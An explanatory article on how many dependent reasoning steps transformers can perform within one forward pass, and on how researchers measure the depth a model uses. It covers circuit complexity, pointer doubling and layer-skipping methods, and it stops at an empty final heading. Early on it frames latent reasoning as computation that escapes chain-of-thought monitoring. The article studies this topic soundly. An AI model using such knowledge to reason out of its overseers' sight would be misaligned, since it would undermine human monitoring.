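# How Much of Their Depth Transformers Use for Multi-Step Reasoning

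## What serial depth means in a transformer

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all leading language models. It predicts what comes next in a text by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers, each of which works on what the layers below it have produced. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in that computation where every step needs the result of the one before. A large model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes, but its serial depth is much smaller because most of them run in parallel.

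Many models now also reason in writing, producing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary text, before they answer. AI developers monitor these steps for signs of misbehaviour. Latent reasoning takes place in a model's internal activations and leaves no text to monitor. The stack of layers limits how many dependent steps of latent reasoning a model can perform, though a trained model may carry out fewer.

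### One forward pass

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position in the sequence, and the model turns it into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. A forward pass is one complete run from the input tokens to a prediction of the next token.

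Each layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It gives each position a weighted mixture of information from only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. Several attention heads do this in parallel, so one head can fetch the subject of a sentence while another fetches a date. The second sublayer, a feed-forward network usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately.

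Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Write h(l) for the residual stream as it enters layer l, a(l) for the output of that layer's attention and m(l) for the output of its MLP. Then:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

The order within a layer matters a little because the MLP can use the information attention has just added. Attention reads h(l), and the MLP then reads h(l) + a(l) (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*). Both read a rescaled copy of the stream, but the rescaling makes no difference here. After the last layer, an output head turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

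Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and every sublayer output so far. Information stays there until a later layer cancels it out. Layer 40 can read something that layer 3 wrote even if the 36 layers in between didn't use it.

### Why the stack limits the chain

Within one forward pass, a result that layer l computes at some position is available only to higher layers, at the same position or later ones. The result enters the stream in h(l+1), and only layers l+1 and above read that version of the stream or later ones. Earlier positions cannot use the result because each position attends only to itself and the positions before it.

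A result that depends on an earlier one has to come from a higher layer. Each step in a chain of dependent results therefore moves up at least one layer, so a model with L layers can compute a chain of at most L results, or 2L if attention and MLP count as separate steps. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied open models with between 32 and 80 layers.

A longer input does not add serial depth, even though the model runs every layer at every position. A position can take from an earlier one only what that position held on entering the same layer, so information that moves to a later position also moves up a layer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the forward pass as a circuit that longer inputs make wider but never deeper.

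Writing a token does get around this depth limit. Suppose an 80-layer model reaches a partial result at layer 70. Only the ten layers above can use that result, whether at this position or a later one. If the model writes the result as a token, the token enters at the bottom of the next position, and all 80 layers can use it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that this is the only way for information in a transformer to get from later layers back to earlier ones. A model that writes T tokens runs T forward passes in a row, so its longest possible chain grows to about T times L layers. However, a token carries much less information than the residual stream, because it is a single choice from the vocabulary rather than a vector of thousands of numbers.

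Some recent models, called looped transformers, feed the output of a block of layers back into the same block without writing anything in between, as Kahn (2026) explains in a *Fortune* article on OpenAI's Astra model. The limit on serial depth then depends on how many times the model applies a layer, not on how many different layers it has, so looping raises the limit but doesn't remove it. According to Raschka in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, the small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B sends its input through 22 layers twice, for a total of 44 layer applications. Raschka also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the computation depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

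### Side by side or one after another

Suppose a model must answer two questions immediately, without writing out any steps. The first is "What is the age at which Nikola Tesla died plus the atomic number of iron?" Tesla died at 86 and iron is element 26, so the answer is 112. The second is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The answer is radon, element 86. Each question draws on two stored facts, but they make different demands on depth.

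Suppose a 32-layer model takes ten layers to recall a fact (the figure is invented, and real recall is less tidy). For the sum, layers 1 to 10 recall 86 at the position of "Tesla" and 26 at the position of "iron". Attention in layer 11 can bring both numbers to the last position, where the next few layers add them. For the element, layers 1 to 10 also recall 86, but the lookup of element 86 can't start until layer 11 and runs to layer 20. A third lookup that depended on the second would run to layer 30, leaving too few layers for a fourth. Yet the same model could recall a dozen unrelated facts in its first ten layers if each had its own position.

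The sum is technically a chain too, because the model has to recall the numbers before it can add them. The difference becomes clearer with longer questions. Summing five recalled numbers takes one round of lookups and three rounds of adding in pairs. Five chained lookups take five rounds, each of which has to find a stored fact, and the later rounds have to find theirs in the higher layers.

Researchers call each lookup in such a chain a hop, and they call the unstated answer that joins two hops the bridge entity. The standard example comes from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024): "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first hop goes from the song to its singer, Stevie Wonder, and the second goes from Stevie Wonder to his mother, Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, and the prompt never names him. In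 the radon question, the bridge entity is the number 86.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, by Greenblatt, contrasts sums with chains to measure how much an extra dependent lookup lowers accuracy. One set of questions asked for the sum of two facts. Another asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds one lookup to the end of the chain. Claude Opus 4.5, with each question repeated five times, got 85.7% of the sums right and 7.3% of the elements. Gemini 3 Pro, with filler text after each question, got 89.0% and 36.0%. Some of the drop could come from having one more fact to recall, so Greenblatt also compared sums of N facts with chains of N hops. Models did better on the sums, but by less than Greenblatt had expected, so recalling many facts in parallel also lowers accuracy.

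### Available, required and used depth

"Depth" can refer to the architecture, the problem, or what a trained model does, and arguments about latent reasoning go wrong when they confuse these meanings.

Available depth is the longest chain of dependent steps that the architecture permits in one forward pass. An ordinary 80-layer transformer has an available depth of 80 if each layer counts as one step, but that unit is a convention. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask whether a normalisation step should count as its own layer, and whether attention is "deeper" than a plain linear map. They count simple arithmetic operations instead of layers so that different architectures can be compared. Layers are an adequate unit for studying what happens where inside a single model.

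The required depth of a problem is the smallest number of dependent steps that can solve it, with no limit on how much work is done in parallel. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven additions in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one remains, still takes seven additions but only three rounds, so the required depth is three. The number of hops in a question can therefore be larger than its required depth. When a prompt states all the links of a chain, a model can join neighbouring links in parallel and then join the resulting pieces in the same way. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) derives from this that L layers can cover far more than L reasoning steps.

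Under this definition, a table of every possible input and its answer would make almost any problem shallow if storage were unlimited, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues cap the size of the circuit. Real models are also limited in size, but they still have plenty of room to memorise answers to particular questions.

Used depth is the number of dependent steps that a trained model carries out on a given input. It can never exceed available depth and may fall far below it. It may also fall below the number of hops in the question, so a right answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it. Yang and colleagues note that a model may combine several routes to one answer, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to real multi-hop reasoning. If a model has often seen "Superstition" and "Lula" in the same articles, it can name Lula as the mother of the song's singer in one step, without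 first identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder. Common phrases can also reduce the effective number of hops. Greenblatt gives the example of "17th US president", a phrase so often attached to Andrew Johnson that a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

Wrong answers are not a much better guide to how much depth a model used, because a model can complete the first hop and then fail on the second. Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity inside models in many of the cases where the final answer was wrong. To find used depth, researchers have to examine the layers directly, or interfere with them and see what changes.

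### Chains across layers, or many small adjustments

The additive residual stream allows a transformer to use many layers in two ways. In the first, each group of layers builds on the results of earlier ones. For example, one group finds the age, the next uses it to find the element, and a third might then find who discovered it. In the second, each layer reads much the same information and adds a small correction to the prediction. That correction would be nearly the same if a neighbouring layer were missing. Both ways use all the layers, but only the first uses them as a long chain of dependent steps.

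The second picture comes from work on image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks with the same additive design. Data can go through each block or skip it, so a network of n blocks contains 2^n routes from input to output (eight for three blocks). Most routes are much shorter than the network. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of them pass through between 19 and 35 blocks. These counts are weak evidence by themselves, because each block transforms the sum of everything that reaches it, so the routes are not separate calculations. The deletion experiments are stronger evidence. For most blocks, removing a single one from a trained network caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, while removing any one layer from an older design without skip connections cut accuracy to chance.

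Csordás and colleagues asked whether deeper language models combine features into higher-order computations that a shallow model could not perform, or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. Their tests on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families favour the second answer, most clearly in the upper half of the layers. If that holds generally, adding layers makes predictions more accurate but does not lengthen the chains of reasoning that a model can complete without writing out intermediate steps. If models do build such chains across layers, any added depth could allow more latent reasoning. The same model may also do both. It might chain lookups in its lower layers and make small corrections in the upper ones, or use a long chain for one question and a memorised answer for the next.

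## How many dependent steps a fixed number of layers can carry out

A model with L layers can compute a chain of at most L dependent results, but how much reasoning fits into such a chain depends on the problem. For some problems, the required depth grows so slowly that a few dozen layers could cover thousands of steps. For others, it seems to grow almost as fast as the size of the problem. Theorists studied the same question for parallel computers long before transformers existed, and many of their results also apply to transformers.

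### Transformers as shallow circuits

The usual theoretical model is the Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates through which bits flow in one direction. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that circuits suit transformers because attention layers behave like a fixed number of parallel stages. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study circuit families, with one circuit for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

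TC0 is the class of problems that such families can solve with constant depth, polynomial size and threshold gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. Given the bits 110011, a gate that tests for "at most three" outputs 0, because four of the bits are 1. Constant depth means that the number of levels stays within a fixed limit, however large n is. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Multiplying two numbers and sorting a list are in TC0.

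*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that log-precision transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Log precision means that the model stores each value in a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough bits to identify any input position (11 bits cover GPT-3's 2,048 tokens) but too few to store a long input in one vector. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any computer program assumed unlimited precision.

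The bound holds because constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate both sublayers. An MLP works on one position at a time, so its input is only about c × log₂ n bits, for some constant c. A table of all possible inputs has about n^c rows, and a circuit of polynomial size can check every row at once. Attention adds up weighted vectors from as many as n positions, and threshold circuits can add n short numbers in constant depth. Each layer therefore needs only a fixed number of circuit levels, so a circuit of constant depth can simulate a fixed number of layers.

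Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a single program with very little memory can generate these circuits for every input length n. This condition, called uniformity, matters because a circuit family without it could have separate answers built in for each input length. Such families can even solve problems that no algorithm can.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from the transformer's parallelism, which also made the architecture successful by letting developers train it at enormous scale. They conjecture that any equally parallel architecture would face similar limits.

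### The assumption behind the limits

The theorem places transformers inside TC0, so it limits their reasoning only if some reasoning problems lie outside TC0. A few very hard problems, including a general form of planning, provably lie outside it. Nobody has proved this for the problems closest to everyday multi-step reasoning, so the limits there rest on the assumption that TC0 differs from a class called NC1.

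NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve in depth proportional to log n when each gate takes at most two inputs. One such problem is evaluating a logical formula with nested ands, ors and nots. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, and theorists generally expect NC1 to contain more. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate formulas of every length. Under the same assumption, these transformers also can't solve the hardest problems in several larger classes, such as deciding whether a path joins two points in a graph, solving systems of linear equations exactly, and working out what follows from a set of if-then rules. If TC0 and NC1 are equal, the theorem gives no reason to think that fixed-depth transformers fail at long formulas.

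The question remains open after a year of major results in complexity theory. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), writes that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. TC0 and NC1 are both traditional classes. Progress from the transformer side is also hard, because lower bounds for encoders (transformers in which every position can attend to every other) would imply circuit lower bounds beyond the reach of known techniques, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out.

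Decoder models, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, are easier to analyse. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites lower bounds for multi-layer decoders that don't rely on unproved assumptions. The proofs treat the model as a communication system whose bandwidth is the number of attention heads times the vector length times the bits per number.

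### Eight hops in three rounds

These results apply when the input grows but the number of layers stays fixed. If the number of layers can also grow, even very slowly, many of the same problems become solvable, because a transformer can often compute a chain of hops in far fewer layers than there are hops.

Suppose a prompt maps each number from 1 to 9 to another number and asks where eight hops from 1 lead. Following the links one by one gives 4, 9, 6, 8, 2, 7, 5 and finally 3. That takes eight lookups in a row. A method called pointer doubling gets the same answer in three rounds:

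| Start | 1 hop (in the prompt) | 2 hops (round 1) | 4 hops (round 2) | 8 hops (round 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

In round 1, all nine entries look up their targets at once, which composes the mapping with itself. For example, 1 → 4 looks up 4 → 9 and becomes 1 → 9, while 2 → 7 looks up 7 → 5 and becomes 2 → 5. Round 2 does the same with the two-hop column. The entry 1 → 9 looks up 9 → 8 and becomes 1 → 8, and 8 is four hops from 1. Round 3 turns four hops into eight.

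The method saves depth by doing more work, using 27 lookups when eight would be enough. Hop counts between the powers of two are only slightly harder to handle. Thirteen hops, for instance, can be split into steps of eight, four and one. A thousand hops take about ten rounds.

Attention is well suited to this. Each entry has its own position in the prompt, and the position holding 1 → 4 can attend to the entry that starts with 4 and copy its target. One attention layer can do this for all entries in parallel. In a decoder, however, an entry can only copy from entries earlier in the prompt. If 4 → 9 comes after 1 → 4, the lookup has to happen at some later position, which makes the method harder to carry out.

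### Why stored facts have to wait

Pointer doubling requires all entries of the mapping to be available at once, and facts learned in training are not available in this way. In the "Superstition" example, the table of people and their mothers exists only in the weights, and a layer can read from it only when the residual stream already contains a particular person. The second lookup therefore cannot happen until the first has identified Stevie Wonder.

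To use doubling here, the model would have to look up the singer's mother for every song it has stored facts about, before identifying which song was relevant. It doesn't have enough positions or enough space in its vectors to do that. It could do something similar when there are very few candidates. For example, if the bridge entity must be one of the twelve months, a model might look up the second fact for all twelve and select one when the first lookup finishes.

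Training could instead store shortcuts in the weights, such as the direct link from "Superstition" to Lula. But a thousand kinds of relation combine into a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples. Many of these make no sense, but the rest are still far too many to memorise in full.

A transformer needs about log₂ k rounds to follow k links stated in its prompt, but generally needs about k rounds to follow k links stored in its weights. An experiment on one kind of chain is therefore poor evidence about the other.

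### How far logarithmic depth reaches

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, connected transformers to massively parallel computation, a theoretical model in which many machines share a job and none can hold the whole input. In each round, every machine computes on the data it has and then exchanges a limited number of messages with the others. They proved that a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out a job of R rounds, using attention to deliver the messages, provided each machine's memory is small enough relative to the input. Conversely, the machines can simulate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L. An algorithm that takes few rounds therefore gives a design for a shallow transformer, and known obstacles to finishing a job in few rounds also limit what shallow transformers can do.

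The main example is a task in which the model makes k hops backwards through a string. One hop takes the current letter, finds its last earlier occurrence and moves to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the "a" before the final one is followed by "b", so one hop from the final "a" leads to that "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two hops lead to "c". Every hop goes backwards, which avoids the ordering problem in decoders.

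Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with one attention head per layer can follow k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down), so eight hops take five layers and a thousand take eleven. They also argue that a much shallower transformer can't do this, at least if its vectors are narrow compared with k. This lower bound depends on another unproved conjecture, that a cluster needs a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. The proofs allow the computation inside each position to be any function. This makes the lower bound stronger, because it applies even to models with that extra power, but it makes the constructions less like real networks.

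Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers with two to six layers on up to 16 hops, and the results matched the formula. Four layers handled up to four hops, five layers up to eight and six layers all 16, with attention patterns close to those in the proof. Recurrent networks, which read the string in order and carry a running summary forward, need at least k layers to do k hops unless the summary is very large.

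A similar method works for tracking a changing situation. In a shell game with three cups, each move swaps two cups, and the player has to know where the ball ends up. Following eight moves one by one takes eight steps. But any two neighbouring moves can be combined into one rearrangement without knowing where the ball is, so eight moves take three rounds of pairing, just as adding eight numbers does.

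The shell game is an example of a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A regular language is a set of strings that such a machine can recognise. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2023) uses the combining trick to design transformers that recognise any regular language with depth proportional to the logarithm of the string's length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) points out that this design is unrealistic in some ways, since it needs new weights for every input length, leaves out the residual connections and relies on special position encodings.

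Merrill and Sabharwal's own version is a looped transformer that keeps the residual connections and uses one set of weights for all lengths. For a string of length n, it repeats a block of eight layers about log₂ n times and ends with nine more. If the layers need not share weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, where the brackets now mean rounding up. So 32 layers suffice for strings of 64 symbols, and 80 layers for strings of 262,144. (The paper's figures, 107 and about 440,000, leave out the rounding.) Some automata need no extra depth as strings grow. For example, a threshold circuit can find out whether a string has an odd number of 1s by counting them.

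To test whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal used a hard automaton that tracks the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. They trained models on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest length n at which accuracy was still at least 95%. For the best models with 6 to 24 layers, the number of layers d followed the line d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, so doubling the length took about five more layers, compared with four in the theory. Widening the vectors helped far less. At six layers, doubling the width added only about seven symbols, although that trend comes from four widths.

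Doubling also solves graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path joins two given points. The model first records which points are joined by a single link. In each round, it then checks for every pair of points whether the paths found so far lead from the first point to some third point and from there to the second. After r rounds, it has found all paths of up to 2^r links. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, so 32 layers could handle 128 points and 80 layers about 2.1 billion.

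The method is less practical than these numbers make it look. For n points, it needs n³ filler tokens as working space, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. A context window of 256,000 tokens, which Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example from a real model, would have room for only about 60 points. The method also uses some attention heads that can attend to later tokens, and an ordinary decoder has no such heads.

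Filler tokens don't remove the need for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width or its number of filler tokens grows polynomially with the input. For some problems, such as working through if-then rules or computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, even logarithmic depth is not enough, assuming that not every efficiently solvable problem parallelises well.

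### What written steps add

How much a chain of thought expands the set of problems a model can solve depends on how fast the number of written tokens grows with input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper shows that a chain of thought with at most about log n steps does not take a transformer beyond TC0, because there are few enough possible chains to try them all at once. If a model writes log₂ n tokens from a vocabulary of size V, there are V^(log₂ n) possible chains, which is polynomial in n for fixed V. A circuit can check in parallel whether the model would have written each token of each chain given the ones before it, then keep the chain that passes.

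A polynomial number of possible chains can still be enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and an input of a thousand tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token chains. No real network could check them all, so the theorem doesn't imply that ten written steps are useless in practice.

If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input, a model can run any finite automaton by writing down the current state after each symbol. Each new state takes one small lookup. Sanford and colleagues cite several proofs that transformers can simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a general computer, with a chain whose length is polynomial in the machine's running time. With polynomially many steps, a transformer can therefore solve every problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time, including the if-then rules that logarithmic depth can't handle. It can't solve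 anything harder, because an ordinary computer can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time.

Written steps can also be an inefficient substitute for layers. On the backwards-hopping task, Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens for k hops, unless it is very wide. For 16 hops, such a model needs at least 16 written tokens, while a six-layer model needs none. They left open how chains of thought compare with depth in models with more than one layer.

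### From possible weights to trained models

The TC0 limits don't apply directly to a question with five hops or a puzzle with twenty rules, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a transformer may solve hard problems easily when the input length n is small. Real models also store numbers in a fixed 16 or 32 bits. That would be more restrictive than log precision for unbounded inputs, but 20 bits are enough to number a million positions.

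The positive results prove only that suitable weights exist, usually by specifying them by hand, and a model trained to predict ordinary text may never find them. Pointer doubling requires consecutive layers to perform the same composition, each on the output of the one before, without other computations overwriting the intermediate tables. The small models that learned to do something like this were trained on huge numbers of examples of a single task. A general language model has to use the same layers for grammar, facts, arithmetic and other tasks, and following a mapping for eight hops without writing anything down may rarely help it predict its training text.

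An 80-layer model therefore has far more layers than the eight-hop problem requires. We cannot tell from theory whether a particular model repeatedly doubles the number of links it has combined, follows the links one at a time until it runs out of layers, or guesses from the numbers that appear most often in the prompt.

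## How researchers measure the depth a model uses

The tools researchers use to study how much depth a model uses don't count dependent steps directly. Each gives a number that is evidence about used depth only under further assumptions, which fail in known ways.

### Path lengths

An early approach, from image recognition, sorts the routes through a residual network by length, the number of blocks a route passes through. Of the eight routes through a network of three blocks, one skips every block, three pass through one block, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. In general, n blocks give n!/(k!(n − k)!) routes of length k, so most routes have a length close to n/2.

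Deleting a block removes every route that passes through it, so it removes a larger share of long routes than of short ones. In the three-block network, deleting one block removes one of the three routes of length one, two of the three routes of length two, and the only route of length three.

Veit and colleagues also asked which routes matter during training. They measured gradients, the signals used to update the weights, in a trained network of 54 blocks. For each length k, they chose k blocks at random, sent the gradient backwards through those blocks and around all the others, and recorded how much reached the input. The amount fell roughly exponentially with k. When they multiplied it by the number of routes of each length, almost all of the gradient came from routes of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all routes. They then retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks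 active in each batch, so that it used mostly routes of about these lengths. Its error rate was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles* was influential, and *On residual network depth* (2025) describes later attempts to formalise its ensemble view. But gradients show which routes shape the weights during training, not how many dependent steps the trained network takes on a given input. The count also leaves out attention, which lets information in a language model move between positions as well as through the layers.

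### The size and direction of each update

In total, layer l adds u(l) = a(l) + m(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) to the stream. For each layer, Csordás and colleagues compute the relative size of this update, ‖u(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v. They also compute the cosine similarity between u(l) and h(l), which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

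Suppose the stream is (3, 4), which has length 5. An update of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so its relative size is 0.2. Its cosine similarity with the stream is 1, so it strengthens what the stream already holds. An update of (−0.6, −0.8) has the same size but a cosine of −1, so it partly erases the stream. An update of (0.8, −0.6) has a cosine of 0 and adds something new.

Both numbers come from a single ordinary run, so they give a quick first look at where the stream changes most, but they are poor evidence of what a layer is for. The stream is a running sum, so it tends to grow, and updates of constant length then become smaller relative to it. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the stream would have length 2 after four layers and length 8 after 64. The next update would have a relative size of 0.5 in the first case and 0.125 in the second, even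 though both layers would be adding something equally new. Training could offset this by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most developers use weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

Cosine similarity can also miss new results. If a layer erases one feature and writes another in the same update, the cosine is negative and doesn't reveal the new feature. Models also seem to pack many features into overlapping directions, so a right angle is only a rough sign that a layer has added something new.

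Some researchers compare whole streams at different layers instead of individual updates. High similarity between streams isn't evidence of idle layers, because later streams include the updates from earlier ones, as Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) explain in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. For example, the streams after layers 30 and 32 have 30 updates in common, so a standard similarity measure would give them 30/32, or about 0.94, even if all updates were equally large and completely distinct. The paper combines the similarities between all pairs of layers into a single "effective depth" between 1 and the number of layers, L. Equally large, completely distinct updates give an effective depth of 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2.

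Most trained models score even lower because their updates resemble one another. But untrained models with random weights score in the same range, so an effective depth of 1.5 doesn't mean that one or two layers do all the computation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effective depth divided by the number of layers was 0.046 after training and 0.035 with random weights.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

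The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's output head to the stream at an intermediate layer:

p(l) = softmax(W · Norm(h(l)))

Here Norm is the model's final rescaling step, W is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score (a logit), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result, p(l), is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Researchers can follow one token, such as "Stevie" in the "Superstition" example, and note the layer at which it becomes likely. They can also compare p(l) with the final prediction, either by counting how many of the five most likely tokens the two share or by computing the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

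A prediction that the output head can first decode at layer 50 may have been in the residual stream much earlier, in a form the head can't decode. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that predictions became decodable at markedly different depths in model families with similar architectures. They suggest that training keeps the residual stream more closely aligned with the output head in some families than in others.

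The tuned lens reduces this problem by training a small adapter for each layer to translate its stream into the form the output head takes as input. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, chose it because its early-layer predictions should be more accurate. Curth and colleagues kept the untrained logit lens because they wanted to know how close the stream already was to a readable answer. An adapter instead estimates what the stream will become after further processing. The Jacobian lens is a newer alternative. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that a measure built on it was more reliable than the logit lens for finding activations that hold a given piece of information.

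Turning these curves into a single depth requires a cutoff, and the result depends heavily on which one is chosen. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses three: the layer where cosine similarity turns from negative to positive, the layer where KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and the layer where top-five overlap first exceeds 0.3. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, these gave the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B effective depths of 12, 24 and 25 layers. With the KL cutoff, one 28-layer reasoning model had an effective depth of 2 on GSM8K, 21 on an easier language task and 25 on competition maths. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

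A more basic problem is that the model may not use the information that researchers can read from it. This applies to lenses and to probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available but doesn't measure whether it has any causal role.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between what probes can read and what affects the answer in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations flipped the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. Similarly, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features most closely aligned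 with a truth-detecting probe in a language model did not necessarily drive the model's behaviour. Seeing "Stevie" at layer 20 is therefore only weak evidence that later layers use the singer to find the mother.

### Skipping a layer

To test whether one layer depends on another, Csordás and colleagues skip layers. They first run a prompt normally and record every update. They then run it again without layer s, so that h(s+1) equals h(s), and let the change carry through the rest of the stack. If u′(l) is the update that a later layer l makes in the second run, its relative change is:

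‖u(l) − u′(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

For example, if layer l normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) when layer s is skipped, the difference has length 3 and the original has length 5, so the relative change is 0.6. A value near 0 means that layer l adds almost the same thing without layer s. Repeating this for every pair of layers gives a grid of how much one layer depends on another. Csordás and colleagues also measure how much each skip changes the model's output, by taking the length of the difference between the token probabilities with and without the skip.

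A layer can affect the output even if no later layer depends on it. Suppose layers 60 and 61 each make the right answer more likely, using information that was already in the residual stream at layer 40. Skipping layer 60 changes the output, but layer 61 still makes the same update. Csordás and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B. The relevant evidence for a chain of dependent steps is therefore a layer's effect on later layers.

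Even a large effect on a later layer doesn't prove that the later layer uses the skipped layer's result. Skipping a layer gives the later layers a residual stream unlike those they received in training, and some of the effect may come from that mismatch.

The results also depend on how researchers combine values from many tokens and prompts. Suppose skipping layer 30 changes layer 45 by 0.9 on one token in a hundred, where the model needs a long chain of steps, and by 0.01 on the rest. The average is about 0.02, which hides the chain. Csordás and colleagues take the maximum instead, because a model may use some later layers only for rare deep computations. However, one odd token can determine the maximum, and most of their experiments use ten problems.

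#### Skipping only at earlier positions

Some of a layer's computation only helps predict the next token, while some produces results that later positions use. To separate the two, Csordás and colleagues choose a position in the text and skip layer s there and at all earlier positions, but not at later ones. They then measure changes only at the later positions. Any change there must have come through attention, so it shows that later positions use what the layer computed at earlier ones.

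This test misses chains that stay at one position. Suppose that at layer 11 the last position of a question receives Tesla's age at death, and by layer 20 it looks up the element at that same position. Both steps are then on the same side of the cut, wherever the cut falls. Scores also tend to fall towards the top of the stack because fewer layers remain to carry a result to another position. The last layer always scores zero because no attention layer comes after it.

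#### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues summarise the earlier-positions test in a single number, the depth score. If e(l) is the importance of layer l, the score is:

d = sum over l of l × e(l) / sum over l of e(l)

For four layers with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1, the weighted average depth is (1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1) / (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 20/10 = 2.0. It would be 2.5 with equal importances and 3.0 with the order reversed. Importance can mean a layer's average effect on the layers above or its effect on the output. Kapl and colleagues use the effect on the output, so their score also doesn't measure how much layers depend on each other.

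The depth score is an average position in the stack, so a score of 2.0 doesn't mean the model took two dependent steps. Importances of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give 2.0 whether layer 3 builds on layer 1 or works independently of it. The score also depends only on the relative sizes of the importances, so it would not change if a harder question made a model rely more heavily on all its layers in the same proportions.

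### Direct links and the order of layers

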